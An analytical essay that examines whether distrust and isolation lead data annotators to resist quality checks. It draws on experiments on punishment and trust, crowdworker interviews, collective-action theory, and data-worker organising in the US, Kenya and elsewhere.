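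The relationship with trust remained when Balliet and Van Lange allowed for differences in wealth, democracy, religious attendance and the design of the experiments. But there were large exceptions. Saudi Arabia had a higher trust score than most of the other countries, and punishment had no effect on cooperation there. Israel had a low score, yet punishment raised cooperation there by about one standard deviation. Twelve of the 18 countries had only one result each.

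The main analysis used 69 results, after merging those that shared a comparison group, but only 18 different trust scores. A simpler calculation, which treats each country's average effect as one observation, gives a correlation of 0.41 between trust and the effect of punishment. Chance alone would produce a correlation at least that strong about 9 per cent of the time. The pattern is plausible, but less certain than the number of participants might suggest.

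Balliet and Van Lange suggest that the effect of a penalty depends on how people interpret it. In a trusting society, someone fined for free-riding may think the punisher was defending the group, feel guilty and contribute more. Where trust is low, the same person may get angry and retaliate. In some societies, players even punish those who contributed more than they did, which discourages high contributors.

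Retaliation can weaken penalties in other settings too. Kamei (2025) had some participants decide in teams of three, whose discussions showed why they punished. Teams acted mostly out of emotion, both when they punished others for contributing little and when they retaliated after losing money. When people could retaliate, penalties had only modest effects, whether individuals or teams made the decisions.

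Distrust can thus increase the demand for penalties while making them less effective. Suppose two groups of 100 annotators introduce peer review with penalties. In the trusting group, ten people are careless. The penalties reform eight of them, but one retaliates by marking down a careful colleague, who then stops trying. The number of careless annotators falls to three. In the distrustful group, 50 people are careless, so the group has far more reason to want the reviews. The penalties reform 20 of them, but 15 retaliate and each drives one careful colleague to give up, so the number of careless annotators falls only to 45.

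Balliet and Van Lange's finding matters more for peer review than for gold questions, because they left out penalties imposed by a central authority, and an annotator who fails a gold question has no colleague to retaliate against. The finding may not carry over to annotation, since their participants were students and the trust scores describe whole societies rather than the people in each experiment. If it does, a buyer with a distrustful workforce should do better by checking the work directly than by asking annotators to penalise one another.

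### Wanting rules from an authority one distrusts

Outside the laboratory, *Regulation and Distrust* (Aghion, Algan and colleagues, 2010) compared countries and found that governments also regulate more where people trust less. The correlation holds for trust in other people, companies and political institutions, and for several kinds of regulation, including product and labour market rules.

The correlation doesn't show whether distrust or regulation came first. Aghion and colleagues propose a model in which people who distrust one another demand regulation, which then discourages them from developing trust. Two otherwise similar countries can therefore settle into different states, one with high trust and few rules and the other with low trust and many rules.

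The model also implies that people in low-trust countries will want more government intervention even though they know the government is corrupt. Aghion and colleagues test this with data on individuals' trust and their beliefs about what government should do, including how those beliefs changed during the transition from socialism. The annotator in the last row of the earlier table reasons the same way. The check unfairly rejects one good label in ten, but the annotator expects careless colleagues to do more damage if nobody checks them. So even people who distrust the company won't necessarily oppose its checks.

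The comparison between voters and annotators has limits. Voters who call for regulation may expect it to apply mainly to businesses, whereas an annotator who wants gold questions will have to answer them. An annotator can also leave a platform more easily than a citizen can leave a country, and so can escape both careless colleagues and an unfair buyer by quitting.

The other half of the model, in which regulation discourages trust, should worry buyers more. If a buyer tests everybody all the time, annotators never find out whether their colleagues would be careful without the tests. They may attribute good work to the tests and keep distrusting the people who did it. More checking could then leave peer distrust as high as before, without making anyone less willing to accept the checks.

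### Crowdworkers and a tool that flags gold questions

The closest evidence on annotators themselves comes from *Addressing labour exploitation in the data science pipeline* (Bates, Gerakopoulou and Checco, 2023), which reports interviews with 20 US workers on Mechanical Turk about a proposed browser tool that would warn them when part of a task was likely to be a gold question. Two of the researchers had helped propose the tool, partly for workers to use together in a "digital strike". If distrust of peers turned people against checks, the tool should have appealed to workers who competed with strangers for scarce tasks.

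Only four of the 20 were largely positive about it, while nine had mixed feelings and seven were largely negative. Contentment with their conditions does not explain this, since 15 complained of low and falling pay, some reporting $2 to $3 an hour for difficult tasks. Eleven depended on the income.

Several workers objected because of what they thought other workers would do. Some called the tool a form of cheating. Others said it would mostly help dishonest people, who might use it to get careless or automated work past the buyer. A number worried about data quality, and some feared that buyers would respond with harder checks or leave the platform, so that honest workers would lose tasks too. Workers with this fear treated the platform's reputation as a common good and opposed the tool because they didn't trust everybody else to protect it.

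Workers who were negative about the tool tended to identify with the buyers and Amazon, while those with mixed or positive views tended to identify with other workers. This is nearly the reverse of what the fourth premise predicts, because the workers who felt closest to their peers were more open to a tool that could weaken a check, and those who worried about cheats preferred to leave the check alone. However, the interviews didn't measure trust on a scale, and views were not neatly divided. Several people who depended on the income thought most crowdworkers were honest, including one who worried about the tool's effect on data quality.

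Not all the workers who were interested in the tool wanted to do less work. Many had lost pay through automated checks, and some gold questions were easy to miss. One worker said a warning "would alert me to pay a little bit more attention". That is understandable, but a warning would still spoil the test, because the buyer needs to know how carefully the worker treats items without one.

In one case from the interviews, workers expelled a man from their online community because he had written a similar script when he started crowdwork. He might have met no objection if he had worked alone. The results may not hold for isolated annotators, because 15 of the 20 participants came from worker forums or a mutual-help group on Slack. For the first ten interviews, the researchers approached the most active members of two forums. People with a reputation among fellow workers have more to lose by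 using a tool that others regard as cheating.

The method of payment may also have affected the answers. The researchers paid participants through Mechanical Turk, which gave them access to each worker's ID, and they paid only after the interview. As Bates and colleagues point out, workers may have worried that the researchers would flag them or refuse to pay. Workers with that worry might hesitate to welcome a tool for getting round the buyers' tests. But participants who knew that the interviewers had proposed the tool might have been too polite to criticise it. The direction of the overall bias is unclear, and 20 interviews can't show how common each view is among crowdworkers, let alone among annotators in other countries.

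Bates and colleagues also asked ten participants about a co-operative owned by its workers, which most of them liked better. They still wanted some control over who belonged to it and how much work members did. One worker wanted to screen new members for a cooperative attitude, and another saw a need for protection against malicious ones. A third thought that people who did little work would be easier to remove online than in a workplace where everyone knew one another. People who objected to control as such would be unlikely to give these answers. The participants' main doubts were whether the co-operative could find enough work and whether it would be fair to its most productive members.

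### Anger at unfair rejection

Workers direct much of their anger about checks at the buyer. *Taking a HIT* (McInnis, Cosley and colleagues, 2016) analysed 437 workers' comments about Mechanical Turk's participation agreement and identified rejected work, which buyers don't pay for, as a major risk for workers. McInnis and colleagues trace unfair rejections to badly designed tasks, unclear instructions, technical errors and malicious buyers, none of which involves other workers.

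An honest mistake by the buyer can do a lot of harm. Suppose a job contains ten gold questions, each asking whether a prompt is safe or harmful, and the buyer rejects the whole job if the annotator misses more than one. An annotator who judges each prompt correctly 95 per cent of the time will lose the job about 9 per cent of the time. If the buyer has recorded the wrong answer to one question, the same annotator will usually be marked wrong on it for answering correctly, and must then get the other nine right. The chance of rejection rises to about 35 per cent. Someone who guesses throughout fails about 99 per cent of the time in either case, so the buyer's error harms careful annotators almost exclusively.

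Annotators who have lost a day's pay in this way may well oppose gold questions, but their opposition isn't a sign that they are careless or distrust their colleagues. If the buyer tells them only that they failed, they can't find out whether their work or the answer key was wrong. Recent reports from AI-training projects describe similar reasons for distrust. Dias reports that Brazilians who classified posts for Meta spent many hours unpaid, and Cox describes instructions that forbid reviewers on OpenAI projects to tell colleagues why they suspect them of using AI.

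Distrust of the buyer can also make labels worse without anyone resisting a check. Doubt about payment may explain why workers in Hettiachchi and colleagues' face-labelling experiment did worse when most of their pay came as a later bonus. An annotator who expects unfair rejections may also start giving the answer they think the buyer recorded instead of an honest one. In safety labelling, that might mean marking every borderline prompt as harmful. The labels would then look consistent, but a classifier trained on them would learn to block too much.

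A buyer who meets opposition to a check therefore needs to know whom the annotators distrust. The buyer could find out by keeping the check but making it fairer, for example by showing annotators after the job which questions they missed, paying for work rejected in error, and letting someone outside the project decide appeals. Annotators who objected to unfair rejection should then object less, while those who wanted to guess undetected would still have as much reason to object. To test the fourth premise, the buyer could ask annotators separately how much they trust their colleagues, their reviewers and the company, then let them choose between two projects with the same pay, only one of which checks everyone's work. If the premise is right, those who trust their colleagues least should be the most eager to avoid the checks, even among annotators who are equally accurate and trust the buyer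 equally.

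## Whether isolated annotators can resist together

An annotator who objects to a check can act alone by turning down the task, leaving the project or doing as little as the check allows. Getting the check changed for everybody usually takes collective action. The conjecture's fifth premise, that annotators can act on their opposition enough to spoil the feedback, could be true of individual or collective action. But isolation should make collective action rarer, judging by both theory and the record of organising so far.

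### Resistance as a common good

Suppose a supplier introduces a review rule that wrongly costs each of its 1,000 annotators $100 in rejected work. If a campaign gets the rule dropped, all of them gain, including those who didn't join. Joining takes five hours, worth $50, and carries a 2 per cent risk of losing a project worth $2,000, so the expected cost is $90. If each supporter raises the chance of success by half a percentage point, joining is worth $500 to the workforce but only 50 cents to the supporter. In Olson's notation, the supporter's share of the gain, F_i, is 0.001. This is less than the ratio of the cost to the group's gain, C/V_g, which is 90/500, or 0.18, so a self-interested annotator stays out.

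An employer can discourage workers from joining a collective effort by punishing those who do. Fasica Berhane Gebrekidan moderated Facebook content in Nairobi for two years through the outsourcing company Sama. According to the Data Workers' Inquiry, a project in which data workers describe their own conditions, she was unlawfully dismissed for trying to form a union. Such a penalty is a selective incentive in reverse, because it falls only on the people who contribute.

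Annotators can raise some objections without organizing. If a supplier has recorded the wrong answer to a gold question and refuses to pay an annotator $15 as a result, the annotator may recover the money with a ten-minute message. The correction also helps everyone else who gets that question. Olson would call these annotators a privileged group, because one of them has enough reason to act alone. But annotators have to know which question they failed, so a supplier that hides this information discourages complaints that would improve its own checks.

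### When people will join only if others do

A campaign's chances don't always rise by the same amount with each new supporter. Five signatures on a petition may achieve nothing, while 500 may be hard to ignore. Oliver and Marwell, in *Whatever Happened to Critical Mass Theory?* (2001), point out that efforts of this kind are hard to start, but that people may join if they expect their contribution to bring in others.

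Heckathorn (1996), in *The Dynamics and Dilemmas of Collective Action*, describes one version as an assurance game, in which each player is willing to cooperate if the other will. Suppose a rule costs each of two annotators $100. The supplier will drop it if both object, and there is a 20 per cent chance that it will do so if only one does. Objecting costs $50 in time and risk. An annotator's expected gain is then:

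| | The colleague objects | The colleague stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| The annotator objects | $50 | −$30 |
| The annotator stays silent | $20 | $0 |

An annotator gains from objecting if the colleague is more than 50 per cent likely to object too. Below that, silence is better, even though both would be $50 better off if they objected together. Heckathorn quotes the social psychologist Bert Klandermans, who wrote that when union members expect few others to take part, the expectation "becomes a self-fulfilling prophecy".

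Distrust therefore makes collective resistance less likely in this game. An annotator who thinks colleagues are dishonest is unlikely to risk a job on their promise of support, though one who only thinks them careless could still expect them to sign a petition. Isolation should have a similar effect. Oliver and Marwell note that people in prisoner's dilemma experiments almost always cooperated when they could talk to one another.

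### Groups that police their own members

Heckathorn also modelled what happens when an outsider imposes a sanction on a group. In the basic case, all the members would rather break a rule, and the outsider punishes everyone if anyone breaks it. Oliver explains in *Models of Collective Action* (1993) that members may then pressure one another into either complying or rebelling. The result depends on the strength of the sanction, the cohesion of the group, and the mix of individual and collective penalties.

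Suppose that ten annotators share an office, and their supplier fines each of them $20 a week if any one of them fails an audit. They could all take more care, which would cost each of them $5 worth of effort a week. Or they could all refuse to work until the supplier withdraws the fine, which, if it succeeds, would cost each of them $8 in lost pay, once. By the second week, refusing is cheaper. Either plan fails if one person doesn't follow it, because one careless annotator brings the fine on everyone and one who keeps working undermines the refusal. The annotators therefore have a reason to police one another whichever plan they choose.

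Heckathorn thought hypocrisy could help collective action start. In many groups it becomes a lasting division of labour, in which some members do the work and others take on the burden of making them do it. Heckathorn argued that very small groups police themselves best. Oliver recalculated the results and found that the best group size increases as the risk of getting caught and punished falls, especially below one in ten.

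Isolated annotators lack most of what this kind of rebellion requires. They can't see whether a colleague has broken a boycott, and they have no friendship or respect to withdraw from someone who has. They also have less reason to try, because the usual checks penalise individuals. Heckathorn's model allows compliance, rebellion or indifference to the outsider, and indifference seems the most likely of the three for a workforce of strangers.

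Contact between annotators can lower the quality of the work the buyer receives, as when annotators competing for promotion discourage one another from doing good work. *Dynamics and Stability of Collective Action Norms* reports a similar danger from computational experiments. A close team that resents its supplier could therefore threaten quality more than thousands of resentful strangers.

### Exit, voice and minimal effort

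The economist Albert Hirschman wrote in 1970 that people disappointed by an organisation can leave, which he called exit, or try to change it from within, which he called voice. Exit needs no cooperation, while voice usually carries more weight when many people join in. Exit can also weaken voice, since the people who care most about quality may be the first to leave, and their complaints might have improved the organisation.

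Workers on Mechanical Turk can exit easily but have little voice. Silberman and Irani, in *Operating an employer reputation system*, describe how workers can preview a task before accepting it and return it unfinished, as they often do if it has technical faults or takes too long. But the buyer may reject finished work for any reason, pay nothing and still use the results. An annotator can also stay and put in minimal effort, which is shirking rather than exit or voice, though the motive may be a grievance instead of laziness.

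Exit alone can make labels less reliable if careful annotators leave at a higher rate than careless ones. Suppose that 80 of 100 annotators are careful. A fair check drives away 15 of the careless ones and eight of the careful ones, so 72 of the remaining 77, or 94 per cent, are careful. A check with errors in its answer key drives away 40 careful annotators, who lose pay for correct answers, and only five careless ones, so 40 of the remaining 55, or 73 per cent, are careful. The annotators don't need to organise or have an opinion of anyone else's work, because each decides individually that the job isn't worth it, as did the workers who quit when they saw a demanding sample.

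A strike, by contrast, would leave the buyer with fewer or later labels. If half the annotators openly refuse to work under a new rule, the labels from the other half are as reliable as before. Label quality falls only if the buyer hires worse replacements or drops a useful check to end the dispute.

To corrupt the labels directly, annotators would have to sabotage them in secret. Suppose that 1,000 annotators are each right 80 per cent of the time, and that a buyer takes the majority of three labels. If 50 of them deliberately give the answer they believe is wrong, the majority's accuracy falls from 89.6 to 86.6 per cent. It would take 300 saboteurs to reduce it to 68 per cent. They would also have to recognise the gold questions, whose answers the buyer already knows, because otherwise they would get four in five of them wrong. Strangers would struggle to arrange sabotage on this scale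 or keep it secret.

### How isolated annotators are

Researchers and buyers often assume that crowdworkers work alone. Gray, Ali and colleagues (2016), in *The Crowd is a Collaborative Network*, tested this assumption on four platforms, including Mechanical Turk and UHRS, Microsoft's internal marketplace for small tasks. They collected 1,364 surveys from workers in India and the United States and interviewed 118 workers in India in person between 2013 and 2015.

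They also posted a task on Mechanical Turk that paid 25 cents to anyone who marked their location on a map and reported how they had found the task. Of the 4,856 responses, 41.3 per cent came through online forums and 36.0 per cent through a search of the site. The forums' share was 55.4 per cent on days when more than 100 people did the task and 21.8 per cent on quieter days. Most of the big surges coincided with forum posts about the task. The task paid unusually well for less than a minute's work, which gave people more reason to recommend it, so forums may account for a smaller share of responses to ordinary jobs.

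In the interviews, workers described how they spread such news. Fareed, a worker in Hyderabad, belonged to a circle of about 150 people on Facebook. When good work appeared, some of them would ring each other and hang up before the call connected, which cost nothing. Akbar and his friends discussed tasks at their mosque and talked by phone through the night to stay awake. But they avoided sharing an internet connection for fear that the platform might suspend their accounts. Kali, who worked on UHRS from home in Bangalore, wanted the platform to "open an office so that I can meet my co-workers!"

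Most of this contact was about finding work and avoiding buyers who didn't pay. Only about 10 per cent of the surveyed workers said they typically asked others for help when they didn't understand a task's instructions. Half of those asked on forums or blogs, and half asked friends or relatives. Some workers did share the work itself, like the couple in Chandigarh who passed each UHRS task to whichever of them was better at it. Gray and colleagues warn that majority votes can mislead if workers' answers aren't independent, and suggest that buyers say plainly when a task requires each person to work alone.

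Gray and colleagues found some of their interviewees through forums and referrals, so the interviews probably overstate how connected the average worker is. Workers in India were often unwelcome on forums run from the United States. Workers on UHRS collaborated relatively little, possibly because outside vendors managed them. Each vendor had its own discussion board, and workers had few ways to find people at other vendors.

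AI-training work now looks more like UHRS than Mechanical Turk, with many suppliers, undisclosed clients and short projects. Annotators in a company channel with several hundred others aren't isolated in the ordinary sense, but a supplier that moderates the channel can read any complaint posted there. Confidentiality agreements make it risky to move the conversation elsewhere. AWU-CWA and TechEquity want companies to respect US data workers' right to act collectively without fear of breaching these agreements.

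Isolation makes it hard to find the few people who would do most of the work in a campaign. Suppose one annotator in 100 would put serious time into it. An organiser who knows 20 colleagues has about an 18 per cent chance of knowing at least one such person. If the organiser can reach 500 through a forum, the chance is over 99 per cent. In Oliver and Marwell's simulations, groups whose members differed in what they could contribute acted more often if their contacts ran through a few central people, because an organiser was then more likely to reach the largest contributors.

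### Turkopticon and Dynamo

The longest record of crowdworkers' collective effort comes from Turkopticon, a website and browser extension for reviewing buyers on Mechanical Turk. Silberman and Irani designed it in 2008 after workers complained of low and slow pay, poor communication and arbitrary rejections. Workers rate each buyer mainly on four criteria, including how fairly the buyer evaluates work. They can thus warn others about a buyer who, for example, pays two workers whose answers agree but not a third who disagrees.

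By January 2016, 56,000 people had created accounts, and users had posted 290,000 reviews of 42,000 buyers. Only 1,205 account holders, about 2 per cent, posted a review between 16 December 2015 and 17 January 2016. In any month, most reviewers write a single review, but a dozen or so write more than 50 each. That group, about 1 per cent of the active reviewers, therefore writes at least a tenth of the reviews.

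Olson would have expected most workers to read reviews without writing any. The review system survives because a few people contribute far more than the rest, as in Oliver and Marwell's theory of critical mass, and because its designers did the work of starting it. Reviewers get no obvious selective incentive, since workers who never post can still read the reviews. But a review takes only a few minutes and, unlike a strike, costs the reviewer no income.

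Turkopticon helps workers avoid bad buyers more than it helps them bargain collectively. Silberman and Irani cite a 2014 experiment in which economists found that buyers with good ratings paid effective wages about 40 per cent higher than those with neutral or bad ratings, and attracted workers at nearly twice the rate. An unfair buyer may therefore wait longer for its labels, even though each worker has only decided individually to go elsewhere. Buyers who check work fairly should gain from this, so it is not really resistance to quality control.

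Running the system has still been difficult. Reviewers disagreed, sometimes viciously, about how to review properly, and some users harassed others. Silberman and Irani admit that their attempts to moderate these disputes generally led to further complications.

Salehi, Irani and colleagues (2015), in *We Are Dynamo*, saw the same danger in campaigns. After a year of fieldwork among Mechanical Turk workers, they built Dynamo, a platform where workers could gather around an issue and act on it. They conclude that such efforts can fail through stalling, when people lose momentum before they achieve anything, or friction, when discussion turns into a quarrel. Workers could gather easily on the web but had trouble concentrating on a course of action.

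Their remedy was specially structured work to keep a campaign moving. In Olson's terms, this work is another common good, because everyone who supports the campaign benefits when somebody else chairs the discussion or drafts the letter. Researchers had built the workers a forum, but that and a shared grievance still didn't ensure that they would act.

### US data workers and the Alphabet Workers Union

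An established union can take on costs that scattered workers would each leave to the others. The Alphabet Workers Union, which organises people who work for Google's parent company, is part of the Communications Workers of America. Its report with TechEquity draws on a survey of 160 US data workers and 15 in-depth interviews. One worker it quotes, Kirn Gill II, a search quality rater on Google products, says the low-paid people behind AI are treated as little more than employee ID numbers.

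The median respondent earned $15 an hour for 29 paid hours a week, or $22,620 over a full year. Two-thirds spent at least three hours a week waiting at their computers for tasks, and only 30 per cent said they were paid for that time. Adding three unpaid hours to the 29 paid ones would reduce hourly pay from $15 to about $13.60.

The report lists "unclear evaluation metrics" among workers' complaints about a lack of control over their work. More than half of those who had an estimated time for each task felt that it was often too short to do the task accurately, and 87 per cent of all respondents said they regularly received tasks for which they lacked adequate training. People with these complaints want to know the standard and have a fair chance of meeting it, so a buyer would not address their complaints by removing all evaluation.

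The figures come from campaigning organisations, and workers with grievances may have been more willing to take part. Even in a random sample of 160, a result near 50 per cent would have a margin of error of about eight percentage points. The survey is therefore better evidence of what organised workers object to than of how common each problem is. It is also an example of what a union can add, since no individual rater would have had much reason to pay for a national survey. But raters work through layers of contractors, so a rater who objects to a metric may not know whether the contractor or the client chose it, or which could change it.

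### Organising in Kenya

Workers in Nairobi have gone further towards permanent organisations of their own. In *Data Workers Organizing*, Mathenge documents how the African Content Moderators Union was formed in 2023, after grievances at Sama. Moderators decide whether posts break a platform's rules, which is close to safety labelling. But Sama's staff shared an employer and an office complex, so they were much less isolated than annotators who work from home.

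The Data Labelers Association began with informal conversations among workers from different companies, as its president, Joan Kinyua, recounts in *Organizing Across Borders*. In August 2024, the founders attended a workshop in Nairobi run by German and Kenyan content moderators. The German moderators, from Essen, had already won screen breaks and special glasses to reduce eye strain. The founders decided that their first step should be to form a legally recognised organisation, and they launched the association on 13 February 2025.

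Kinyua writes that trust "was everything" at the beginning, because workers feared retaliation and losing their jobs. They built that trust through regular meetings. This fits the assurance game, since people who have heard colleagues commit have more reason to expect support. Here trust came before collective action, whereas the conjecture is that people who distrust one another will resist.

Outsiders also supplied much of what Olson's theory predicts a large group will struggle to supply for itself. The research institutes DAIR and AI Now, together with Turkopticon, helped pay for the launch. The Kenyan organisation Siasa Place gave strategic advice, and the lawyer Mercy Mutemi taught the founders about their rights. The association offers mental health workshops, mentoring, training and legal assistance. To the extent that only members receive them, these services could serve as selective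 incentives, like the journals and insurance that doctors' associations offer.

Money and organisers were harder to find after the launch. Kinyua says the founders underestimated how much continuing support they would need, and that visibility doesn't automatically bring structural change. In its first four months the association joined a challenge to a bill that it believed would expose workers to exploitation, and signed a cooperation agreement with two other organisations. Kinyua reports no concession from an employer in that time.

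Koebler (2026), in *'AI Is African Intelligence'*, reports that the association is campaigning for better pay, benefits and mental health services, and for an end to harsh confidentiality agreements. In February 2026 it held one of its largest events, at the Nairobi Arboretum, partly to sign up new members. It was still active that autumn, when ISOC LIVE's *Confronting the politics of research and journalism on data work and AI* (2026) advertised the association's 23 October webinar. None of the demands Koebler lists would stop a buyer from testing labels. Ending the confidentiality agreements could even help quality, because annotators would be freer to compare confusing instructions and report faulty answer keys, though they could also share the answers to gold questions.

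### Data Workers United

The newest initiative, Data Workers United, aims to connect such groups across countries. More than 100 people attended its online launch in late November, according to the German article *Datenarbeiter:innen hinter KI vereinen ihre Kräfte* (Dachwitz, 2 December 2026). Participants include data workers from Argentina, Brazil, Kenya, Germany and the United States, as well as DAIR and the Berlin organisation Superrr. A philanthropic body from the network of eBay's founder Pierre Omidyar and his wife Pam funds the initiative, so it doesn't depend on contributions from the workers it hopes to help.

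Over the next two years, the organisers plan to build a network that trains workers, connects them with colleagues and supports them in labour disputes. They also hope to hold a global congress in autumn 2027. Participants at the launch asked for more visibility and recognition, and DAIR's research lead, Milagros Miceli, spoke of fighting for fair pay, protection and respect. It is too early to tell whether any employer will respond.

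One participant asked how to organise where no community exists yet, given that confidentiality clauses often forbid data workers from discussing their jobs. An experienced worker from Venezuela answered that the most important step is to break the isolation by talking to others and collecting information. A Kenyan worker advised looking for people who are going through the same thing. Both workers treated isolation as an obstacle to resistance, whereas in the conjecture it is a cause.
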